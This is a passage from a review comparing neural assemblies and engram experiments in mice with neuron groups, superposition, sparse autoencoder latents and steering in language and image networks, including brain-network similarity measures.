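These groups satisfy a version of the reader-based definition of an assembly, where the reader is the rest of the model and its response is the next-token prediction. The members are also active together, because a neuron with zero activation gets a score of zero.

Joint activity alone was a poor guide to which groups matter. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation without the gradient, the resulting groups covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than shuffled groups. The comparison favors the gradient, because the gradient and the causal tests both measure effects on the same prediction. Still, the result is a reason for caution in neuroscience, where researchers usually have only activity to work with. Shafran and colleagues did find effective groups from activity, but they tested the groups by amplifying them,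 which can change the output even if the model does not normally depend on those groups.

These neuron groups also show overlap and redundancy, both familiar from research on assemblies. The weekday features share neurons, and the addition neurons serve several tasks. The group for "an" keeps working if any one neuron is removed, as Hebb proposed for his assemblies.

None of these studies shows that the members of a group excite each other. Later layers read the residual stream that earlier layers write to, so the layer 2 neuron in the group for "an" could help activate the one in layer 14, but the layer 14 neuron cannot affect the one in layer 2 at the same token. Shilov and colleagues measured how removing members changed the prediction, but not how it changed the activity of the remaining members. The redundancy could come entirely from separate contributions that add up, without the pattern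 completion that Hebb's theory requires.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

These findings have revived an argument about why so many neurons look polysemantic. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed that most of the apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. A neuron first learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" and would seem unrelated to it without the "diy" step.

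The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will combine more unrelated features. Cammarata trained image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones instead had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

Cammarata also disputes an early example of superposition, found with Chris Olah in an image network in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the two assumed that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If so, the combination is not a unit by the reader-based criterion.

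Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Human judgment is also unreliable here. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions as often as in a model's own coordinates.

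*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), relies more on measurement. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the others. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model judged with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

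A neuron can also look polysemantic from its inputs but not from its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Superposition should make this more common, because a neuron always writes along the same direction, so one that served two unrelated features would be expected to write a little of both each time.

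In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### Shared words and shared concepts

A neuron can also appear polysemantic because one word has several meanings. A neuron that only detects the word "bank" may seem to combine two concepts because it responds in texts about loans and in texts about rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how similar MLP activations are for pairs of sentences in four conditions.

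| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | $S_{11}$, highest similarity | $S_{10}$, shared word only |
| Different word | $S_{01}$, shared meaning only | $S_{00}$, lowest similarity |

They summarized the balance between word and meaning as

$$R = \frac{S_{10} - S_{01}}{S_{11} - S_{00}},$$

which is positive when a shared word produces more similarity than a shared meaning. It was positive in all nine models they tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so meaning becomes more important with depth, though the word still dominates.

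Part of this is unavoidable in models that process text from left to right, because they use only the preceding words and the clue to a word's meaning may come later. BERT and ELECTRA, which use the words on both sides, showed a steeper decline with depth.

The problem remained with sparse autoencoders. Of the latents active for ambiguous words, 18% to 36% responded about equally to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better.

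The word-form effect explains only part of the polysemanticity that researchers have reported. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect, 6.5% of the neurons flagged in one layer of GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. The average across layers was 10.4%. They consider this a conservative estimate, and they do not deny that superposition exists.

### What remains unexplained

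On about 90% of prompts, Shilov and colleagues found no group of neurons that passed their tests. They say that the computations behind those prompts may not be sparse in neurons, or that their search may have missed the groups. Superposition therefore remains possible for those prompts, and the results do not settle the dispute. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, the interpretability company that published both Cammarata's essay and the companion study.

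Descriptions that work on ordinary text may also fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate problematic behavior before it is encountered. A neuron's rare roles could matter most for that purpose, even though they contribute little to average loss.

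The claim that neurons are sparse also looks weaker when one counts them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase in loss that Tigges and colleagues had found. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share kept under their rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% if one includes an always-active expert that they had left untouched.

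Needing many neurons is not in itself evidence of superposition, since each could still have one clear role. But it does make a complete explanation of a prediction much longer than the small circuits suggest. In the work of Arora and colleagues, 200 neurons preserved one grammatical choice while the other neurons were held at their average values. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model had to preserve its predictions on ordinary text with every other MLP neuron switched off.

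## Interventions: stimulating assemblies and steering features

Recordings alone may not show which neurons affect a downstream response. Suppose neurons X and Y always fire together because they share an input, but a downstream reader has a synapse only from X. Both neurons predict the reader's response equally well in a recording, but only silencing X would change it. Similarly, a latent can closely track a feature without lying along a direction that any later layer reads. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to change the activity and measure the effect.

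### Reactivating the cells of a memory

In mice, researchers can mark the neurons that are active during an experience and make them fire again days later. Neuroscientists call these neurons engram cells, after "engram", an old term for the physical trace of a memory. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice whose active neurons produced channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a cell fire when blue light reaches it. The drug doxycycline blocked this labeling until two days before the mice received electric shocks in a test box, so the protein appeared in cells that were active during those two days, including during the shocks. The cells were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2% to 4% of neurons are active while the animal is in any one place.

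The mice then went into a different box, where they had never received a shock. Mice freeze when they are afraid, and these mice hardly froze while the light was off. When it was on, how much they froze depended on which cells carried the protein.

| Cells that carried the label | Freezing during light |
|---|---|
| Active around the shocks, one side of the brain | About 15% |
| The same, with one day of labeling instead of two | About 25% |
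| As in the first row, but on both sides of the brain | About 35% |
| Active in the same box, without shocks | No increase |
| Active in a harmless box, before shocks in another box | No increase |
| Active around the shocks, but with a protein that ignores light | No increase |

The box where the shocks took place usually produces about 60% freezing. The harmless-box control is the most informative one. Those mice also had a fear memory, but the light activated cells for a different box and did not increase freezing. Whether light makes a mouse with a fear memory freeze therefore depends on which dentate cells it activates. The cells for the two boxes overlapped only as much as expected by chance.

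Liu and colleagues claim that these cells are sufficient for recall, but not that they are necessary. The next stage of the hippocampus also receives input that bypasses the dentate gyrus, so the memory might survive without them. Later experiments tested this by switching the cells off. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes one by Denny and colleagues, in which inhibiting the tagged cells during recall weakened the fear response.

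Reactivation can also bring back a forgotten memory. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports an experiment on mice that had received shocks at 17 days old and had since forgotten them. When light was shone on the cells labeled in infancy, at 63 days old, the mice froze, but mice that had visited the same box without shocks did not. So a group of cells can still produce a behavior after ordinary experience has stopped activating the cells.

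The frequency of stimulation also matters. Liu and colleagues' method works in the dentate gyrus with 20 pulses of light a second. According to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, tagged cells in the prefrontal cortex and in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, respond better to four pulses a second. A researcher who tried only the higher frequency in those regions could wrongly conclude that the cells were not involved in the memory.

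### A few cells that recruit others

The light in these experiments reached all the tagged cells at once, so the experiments could not test whether activating some of them would activate the rest, as Hebb's definition requires. Holographic stimulation can test this because it shapes a laser beam to hit only chosen neurons while a microscope images the others.

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues trained mice to lick for water when they saw stripes moving in one direction (the Go stimulus) and to hold still for stripes at right angles to it. In each mouse's primary visual cortex, about 14 of the imaged neurons formed an ensemble that responded to the Go stimulus. The researchers used a statistical model of the recordings to identify the members most strongly linked to the others.

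When the stripes were faint, an average of 4.2 ensemble members were active in trials where the mouse licked correctly. Stimulating as few as two of the selected neurons raised the average to 9.7, while it was 4.7 when other members of the same ensemble were stimulated. Stimulating the selected neurons also raised performance (the rate of correct licks minus the rate of wrong ones) from 58.3% to 82.6%. However, about two fifths of that gain came from fewer wrong licks, and a stronger response to the Go stimulus does not obviously explain why a mouse would lick less often in response to the other stimulus.

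The reverse experiment used clearly visible stripes. Stimulating 6 to 13 neurons outside the ensemble during the Go stimulus cut the ensemble's response rate from 88% of presentations to 4.3%. Performance fell from 81.5% to 66.8%. The mice should have done much worse if they had needed this particular ensemble, although Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that ensembles can be necessary and sufficient for the behavior. Neurons outside the imaged area probably carried enough information for the task.

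They also stimulated two of the selected neurons while the mice looked at a gray screen. This activated the whole ensemble in only about 5% of trials. Performance was 70.8% in those trials and 18.3% in trials where only part of the ensemble responded. Because the researchers sorted the trials by how the ensemble had responded, alertness or some other changing state could have caused both the full response and the lick.

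Marshel, Kim and colleagues, in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), stimulated larger groups and controlled more carefully for what the mice had learned. They chose about 40 neurons that preferred vertical stripes and about 40 that preferred horizontal ones, along with random groups of the same sizes. After training, mice told the two tuned groups apart 89% of the time with no image on the screen, compared with 91% for real stripes. Stimulating a tuned group also activated other neurons with the same preference. The analysis excluded every neuron the laser had ever targeted and any neurons close to those, so stray light is an unlikely explanation. A classifier trained on responses to real stripes could identify the orientation from the unstimulated neurons, and it became almost perfectly accurate once the laser stimulated about 20 neurons.

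In the two most sensitive mice, stimulating two neurons per group in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, was enough for the mice to choose correctly more often than chance (based on 24 trials in one mouse and 23 in the other). No mouse could do this with single neurons. Marshel and colleagues' theoretical model suggests why there should be a threshold. In a network of $N$ similarly tuned neurons, it takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ extra active neurons to set off the whole network, so the network is sensitive to small inputs but random firing doesn't set it off often.

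Only one of seven mice could tell the tuned groups apart at first. The other six needed several sessions in which the laser accompanied faint stripes. Two results suggest that they did not just learn two arbitrary signals. Mice that had learned one pair of tuned groups immediately succeeded with new neurons that had the same preferences. With random groups, only three of the seven mice ever learned the task, and what they learned did not transfer to new random groups.

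After training, however, even random groups recruited neurons that preferred the stripes they had been paired with, and the tuned groups recruited more neurons than before. Untrained mice also showed selective recruitment, so the training strengthened existing connections. Recruitment strength in a trained animal therefore overstates what the cortex does on its own.

Later work shows that recruitment alone is weak evidence of an assembly. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, spikes from a single stimulated neuron in mouse visual cortex led to rapid, widespread excitation. The right neurons must respond, and whether they do can depend on the size of the stimulated group. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* finds that stimulating similarly tuned neurons with light can either activate or suppress others with the same preference,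 depending on how many are stimulated. So one experiment might find pattern completion and another the opposite because they stimulated groups of different sizes.

*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* applies the method to illusory contours, which are edges that an observer sees even though the image contains only the shapes around them. Some neurons respond to the illusory edge and others to parts of the surrounding shapes. Stimulating the neurons that respond to the illusory edge led to pattern completion within the visual cortex.

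*Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* describes a newer experiment in which mice pushed or pulled with a forelimb while a microscope imaged neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in action. A classifier picked out the neurons that best distinguished pushes from pulls. In a later session, as soon as the mouse's force crossed a threshold, a laser either activated the push group or the pull group for a tenth of a second, or stayed off. This design can separate a specific effect from a general disturbance because the laser could activate either group during either movement. The researchers conclude that such groups control the details of an action.

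### Steering a language model with latents

The equivalent experiment in a language model is to set a latent to a high value and let the model generate text. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with their one-layer model. Fixing the Arabic-script latent at a high value made the model produce Arabic text, and doing the same with a base64 latent made it produce base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). In both cases the output resembled the text that normally activates the latent, which was one of their criteria for a good decomposition.

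Later researchers asked whether latents steer better than simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods in *AxBench*, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and 500 concepts. Another language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a grade of 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

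| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| A single direction trained for steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 |
| Mean activation on texts with the concept, minus the mean on texts without it | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.17 |

Prompting's advantage provides little evidence about latents because prompting uses the model's normal route to the concept, much like showing the mouse real stripes. The difference of means is a fairer comparison. It needs only labeled examples and a subtraction, and it still did slightly better than a latent, even though the concepts came from written descriptions of latents.

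Those descriptions may be part of the problem, because they summarize the texts that activate a latent, and a latent that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, scored latents separately for how well they describe the input and for their effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both. Excluding latents with little effect on the output improved steering two to three times, making it competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples. The low average in *AxBench* is therefore due partly to the choice of latents and partly to the latents themselves.

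Two 2026 comparisons described earlier, Shone and Dunlap's with single neurons and Korznikov and colleagues' with dictionaries held close to random directions, also found no clear advantage for latents. All of this evidence concerns how useful latents are for controlling a model. A direction can control a model well even if the model never uses it, just as electrically stimulating a nerve can move a leg without reproducing how the brain moves it. A latent that the model does use may steer badly if it needs other features to be active at the same time.

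### Do transformers complete patterns?

In the visual cortex, stimulating two neurons could more than double the number of active ensemble members. The closest test in a transformer would be to activate two members of a neuron group on a prompt where the group is inactive, then record the activations of members in later layers. Shilov and colleagues did not take this measurement when they ablated the group for "an".

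Researchers have looked instead at what happens between two natural states. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activation vectors $h_A$ and $h_B$ that two prompts produce at an early layer, replaced the model's activation with

$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_A + \alpha\,h_B,$$

and let the remaining layers run. As $\alpha$ increased from 0, the output at first hardly changed. Then it changed sharply over a short stretch and settled near the output for the second prompt. The flat parts, or plateaus, became clearer with more training and in larger models. Prompts with similar meanings tended to lie on the same plateau.

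This looks like the behavior of an attractor network, which restores damaged patterns. One would also expect it if the model removes small errors from interference before they build up. But simpler mechanisms also produce plateaus.

One of them is the step that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the difference in logits between two possible next words moves in a straight line from 6 to −6. The first word's probability falls only from 99.8% to 95% in the first quarter of the path, then drops to 5% by the end of the third quarter. This plateau involves no correction, and it disappears if one plots the logits. Another is the rescaling that transformers apply to vectors before each sublayer. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ have equal length and are at right angles, the rescaled vector turns by 18 degrees in the first quarter of the path and by 27 degrees in the second. Rescaling therefore bends the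 curve slightly toward a plateau. It does so even in untrained models, whereas the plateaus develop during training, so rescaling cannot be the whole explanation.

A more serious alternative is that later layers don't respond to the disturbance. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and an experimenter reduces it to 0.8. If a later neuron's response depends only on whether the strength exceeds 0.5, the output stays the same and the residual stream still contains 0.8. If the model corrects the error, some later layer adds about 0.2 along the feature's direction. The output is the same in both cases, but the experimenter can tell them apart by measuring the feature again a few layers later. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's evidence that later computation corrects errors in specific features is therefore more relevant than the plateaus themselves.

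Even that kind of correction would fall short of pattern completion, because restoring a feature from 0.8 to 1 involves only that feature. Completing a pattern means using the features that are present to activate absent ones that usually accompany them. A model trained to predict text must do something like this whenever it infers an unstated fact, but inference from one set of features to another is ordinary feed-forward computation. It would count as completion in Hebb's sense if the relation also held in reverse, so that any sizeable part of the group could activate the rest. Because the layers run in order, a group spread over several of them can be completed in at most one direction at a given token, from earlier layers to later ones.

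### How interventions can mislead

A positive result from either kind of intervention can come from activity that never occurs naturally. In Marshel and colleagues' trained mice, the unstimulated neurons responded more strongly than they did to real stripes. Light can also activate neighboring neurons by accident, which limits the precision of holographic experiments. *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo* (Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to reduce this. Sakurai and colleagues add that stimulating one place can change firing across the whole brain, so the behavior may come from a new pattern of activity rather than from the old assembly. They also note that neurons may have changed their roles between the labeling and the test.

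In a transformer, an experimenter can change one direction exactly, leave everything else at that layer alone, and run the same input again without the change. The remaining difficulty is that when the change is unnaturally large, like the tenfold signal that Feucht and colleagues needed, a strong effect may come from the size of the change.

A change of normal size can also create an unnatural combination of latents. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents. Even when these resembled real activations in how many latents were active and how similar the latents' directions were, the plateaus around them were less pronounced, meaning that the model was more easily disturbed. Adding a latent to an unrelated text may therefore give a misleading picture of its usual effect.

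Removal has a similar problem. Setting a neuron's activation to zero is a large change if it is usually around 2. Setting it to its average, as Arora and colleagues did, is a smaller change. Copying a value from another real prompt, as Feucht and colleagues did between arithmetic and calendar questions, keeps each number within its normal range, though the result may still be a combination the model has not produced before.

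### When to call a latent a unit

Each of these mistakes suggests a control. A researcher who claims that the network uses a latent as a unit should be able to show four things.

| Requirement | Test | Main control | Closest evidence in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the latent where it is normally active | Remove an equally large part of the activation along another direction | Inhibiting tagged cells weakens recall |
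| Sufficiency | Add the latent where it is inactive | Add the difference of means at the same strength | Light on tagged cells causes freezing |
| Natural strength | Repeat the test at strengths that occur in ordinary text | Random directions at the same strengths | Liu and colleagues found that light activated about as many cells in the next hippocampal region as the shock box did |
| Specificity | Check that the claimed output changes and related ones do not | A latent for a similar concept | Cells from a harmless box cause no freezing |

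The requirements are not equally strict. A latent can fail the necessity test because the network has a substitute for it, as it does for any one of the six neurons behind "an". Before concluding that such a latent is unused, a researcher should remove it together with its near-duplicates, which large dictionaries often contain. A latent can also fail the sufficiency test because it works only in combination with others. Failing the specificity test is worse, because the effect then gives no reason to prefer this latent's description over another. Poor decoding doesn't count against a latent because, as Shi and colleagues note, a later layer may use a feature without recovering its exact value.

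Subtracting the Arabic-script latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and this test is automatically at natural strength because it removes only the activation already present. Pinning the latent to a high value produced Arabic text, which supports sufficiency, but at a strength the experimenters chose. The case would be stronger if smaller values, like those the latent reaches on real text, raised the probability of Arabic in proportion. It would also help to know whether the difference between the mean activations on Arabic and other text worked equally well in these tests. If it did, the experiments would show that the model uses a direction for Arabic script, but would give no reason to think that the autoencoder had found that direction more exactly than the difference in means does.

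## Direct comparisons of brain codes and network codes

Most of the studies discussed so far examined either brains or artificial networks. Some researchers have applied the same analysis to both, usually with photographs, which can be shown to people, monkeys and networks. It is then hard to tell whether similar results come from similar codes or only from the shared method and images.

### Are directions easier to interpret than neurons?

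In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) asked whether combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons. They used k-means clustering to group images that produced similar activity, and treated the center of each group as a direction in activation space. For each neuron and each direction, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how similar those images were to each other.

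Klindt and colleagues also automated an experiment that other researchers had run with people. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it strongly. The automated version replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The program's choices agreed moderately well with people's in the early layers of a network (up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

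In an early layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, the directions scored higher on average than the layer's 256 neurons. They also scored higher than directions from principal components, independent components or a sparse autoencoder. The same analysis of three brain datasets gave similar results:

| Brain data | Images shown |
|---|---|
| 449 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a high-level visual area | 1,379 faces and objects |
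| 159 neurons in a macaque face area | 2,100 human and monkey faces |
| fMRI from eight people | 9,000 to 10,000 natural images per person |

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The directions in the fMRI data also generalized across people and sessions better than single voxels did.

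Klindt and colleagues concluded that the brain might use superposition, but there are simpler explanations. Images near the center of a k-means group produce similar activity across the whole layer, while a single neuron's top images need only share that neuron's activity. The group's images should therefore look more alike in any network that responds similarly to similar images. This advantage over single neurons was already present in an untrained network. Training shifted the units' responses from simple properties such as color toward the kind of object shown.

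Averaging could explain much of the better transfer in fMRI. If noise limits the correlation between a voxel's responses in two sessions to 0.2, the average of 20 voxels with the same signal and independent noise would have a correlation of 0.83 between sessions, whether or not the brain uses superposition.

The result also does not require more features than neurons. In ResNet50, 128 directions scored about as well as 512, and a rotated code with orthogonal directions could produce the same advantage over single neurons.

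### How superposition can hide a match

If two networks store the same features but mix them differently, comparing their neurons can make the networks seem less alike than they are. Suppose two networks each store four features in two neurons, where negative values stand for activity below a baseline:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_3 - f_4$ |
| Network B | $f_1 - f_3$ | $f_2 - f_4$ |

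The features are independent, equally common and rarely active, and their strengths are never negative. A ReLU decoder can then recover all four features almost perfectly from either network, because it can separate two rare features stored as a difference.

But each neuron in A shares just one of its two features with each neuron in B, so every correlation between them is ½ or −½. Even with linear regression, the best prediction of B's first neuron from both neurons of A is $\tfrac12(f_1 - f_2 - f_3 + f_4)$, which explains only half of that neuron's variance. A researcher could conclude that the networks share only half of their content.

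The measure can even rank networks in the wrong order. A third network with neurons $f_1 - f_2$ and $f_3 - f_5$ shares only three features with A, but its neurons have correlations of 1 and ½ with A's, averaging 0.75.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover such hidden matches. They trained small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with two random starting points for each size. Almost every neuron mixed the shared features differently from its closest counterpart in the other network, with a correlation below 0.5. When they compared autoencoder latents instead of neurons, the match rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had kept different features.

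The next comparison was between pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting point. Using latents improved the one-to-one match in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50.

Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict fMRI responses in high-level visual areas from either a network's neurons or its latents. Using latents instead of neurons improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. These figures are for one person, but three others showed a similar pattern.

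The gain is consistent with superposition in the image networks, but it could also arise because latents are a nonlinear function of the neurons' activity, which lets a regression on latents fit relationships that a regression on neurons cannot. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be building a new representation rather than undoing superposition. They also left the brain data as voxels, so the experiment could not show superposition in the cortex.

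### Similarity measures that avoid matching neurons

Some similarity measures compare two systems without matching individual neurons. For every pair of inputs, representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar the two responses are within each system, then correlates the two systems' lists of similarities. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities between inputs. Rotating a network's activity leaves both scores unchanged, so one might expect them to be unaffected by how features are packed into neurons.

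In April 2026, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that packing affects them too. Let $z$ be the list of feature strengths and $y = Az$ the activity, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. The similarity between inputs $i$ and $j$ is then

$$y_i^{\top} y_j = z_i^{\top} G z_j, \qquad G = A^{\top}A.$$

The matrix $G$ holds the overlaps between all the feature directions. For independent features with equal variance and many inputs, both RSA and CKA, in their linear versions, give approximately

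$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

which compares the overlaps in the two systems. For networks A and B above, this equals ½, even though they store the same features.

If two systems pack $n$ features into $m$ neurons along unrelated random directions, the score is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. A thousand features in 100 neurons would give a score of about 0.09, even if one could recover every feature from both systems. Liu and colleagues also found the wrong ranking described above in simulations, where pairs that shared only some features could score higher than pairs with identical features if the latter were more heavily compressed.

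They also tested pairs of trained image networks, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one network's autoencoder latents predicted the other network's activity better than its neurons did. However, the autoencoders were trained jointly, partly to reconstruct each network's activity from the other's latents, so the better prediction is weaker evidence of superposition than it may seem. The study did not include brain recordings.

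### Sparse concepts and brain responses to stories

Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, applied sparse codes to language. They wanted to use word embeddings to predict fMRI responses in people listening to stories. Researchers usually fit a set of weights for each voxel and then use them to infer which concepts the voxel responds to. Superposition in the embeddings can make that inference impossible.

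For example, suppose that the concepts of time, space and number have directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ in a two-dimensional embedding, 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so

$$w_1 = -w_2 - w_3 .$$

If a voxel's fitted weights equal $w_1$, one can describe the voxel equally well as responding to time or as being suppressed by both space and number. The two descriptions give exactly the same predictions from the embedding, so no amount of brain data can show which is correct.

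Zeng and Gallant converted the dense embeddings into a longer list of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms", each with its own coordinate. Time and space then have separate weights, which distinguish a voxel that responds to time from one that space suppresses. A word about space alone should leave the first voxel's response unchanged but lower the second's. The sparse model predicted the fMRI responses as well as the dense one did, and its weights were easier to interpret. This let them separate the overlapping maps of time, space and number in the cortex.

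The superposition in this study is in the word embeddings. Both models used the same brain data and differed only in how they described the words. A cortex with separate neurons for time, space and number would fit the results equally well, because a voxel that responds to all three may contain separate neurons for each. Showing superposition in the cortex would require recording its neurons and recovering more features than the recorded population has dimensions.

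The equal accuracy also complicates the argument that disentangling features improves predictions of brain activity. If voxels respond linearly to concepts that a linear readout can't separate in the dense embedding, sparse atoms should predict better. Perhaps they didn't because the dense embedding already contained enough linearly readable information, or because errors in the sparse code cancelled the gain. Murphy and colleagues' sparse word vectors were likewise easier to interpret but no better at predicting brain scans.

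### Do brains and networks share preferred axes?

The argument that superposition hides matches between systems assumes that different systems mix features in unrelated ways. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether the responses of individual units recur across systems more than the overall geometry of the activity would predict. They found evidence against treating neurons as an arbitrary set of axes.

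The test pairs each unit in one system with the unit in the other whose responses correlate with it most strongly, then measures the correlation on new stimuli. It repeats the matching after randomly rotating one system's activity. Rotation preserves every distance between activity patterns, so RSA would give the same result before and after, but the correlations between matched units can change. For example, if two systems each have one neuron for each of two independent features, the matched neurons have a correlation of 1, and rotating one system's axes by 45 degrees lowers the best correlation to 0.71. If the original axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would not change the correlations on average.

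Khosla and colleagues found axes that are consistent across individual brains, across artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream neurons.

Artificial networks can develop axes similar to the brain's without having similar needs. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that networks develop units selective for particular categories even though they have no information about the categories' importance to people. But Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, report systematic differences between the networks' selectivity and that seen in human fMRI responses.

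*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2026) applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models and a second version of one of them trained from a different random start. It compared these with one another and with fMRI responses from nine people who read up to 627 sentences, using brain regions that respond selectively to language.

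| Compared with | Correlation with original axes | Correlation after random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| fMRI, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| fMRI, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The correlations are low, partly because the test predicts each voxel from only one coordinate. Rotation reduced the match to the brain by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in the other, and the average match fell for every model in both experiments.

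This result qualifies the background section's claim that residual-stream coordinates are arbitrary. Although the architecture allows any rotation, training seems to favor some axes slightly. Across five sizes of Pythia model, the average advantage of the original axes over random ones grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the optimizer Adam may be responsible, because it scales the update to each weight separately, but they did not test this explanation.

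The original axes were still far from the best ones. De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the strongest one-to-one matches, and it outperformed the original axes for every model and every target. Khosla and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the original axes were much closer to the best possible in sensory cortex and vision networks. So although the residual stream's coordinates carry some information, a search for its features should not be limited to them.

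Networks can share axes and still use superposition. If network B had mixed its four features in the same pairs as network A, the two networks' neurons would match perfectly, and each neuron would still respond to two unrelated features. The $m/n$ estimate requires the mixtures to be unrelated across networks, and the results do challenge that assumption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of tuning recur across individuals and species.

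### Noise as a possible shared cause of sparse codes

Brains and networks might also develop similar codes because they face similar problems. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) tested whether noise could be one such problem. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to reconstruct small photographs from copies with random noise added to the pixels. Unlike Olshausen and Field's training objective, theirs did not penalize activity.

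As the noise increased, fewer neurons were active for each image. The ReLU blocks any input below a neuron's threshold, so noise rarely activates a neuron whose noise-free input is far below it. Noise activates a neuron half of the time if its noise-free input is at the threshold, but only about once in 740 cases if that input is three standard deviations below. Training therefore favors neurons that stay well below the threshold for most images and rise far above it when they do respond, so that noise does not switch them off. Noise also favors neurons that specialize in features that vary strongly across the images.

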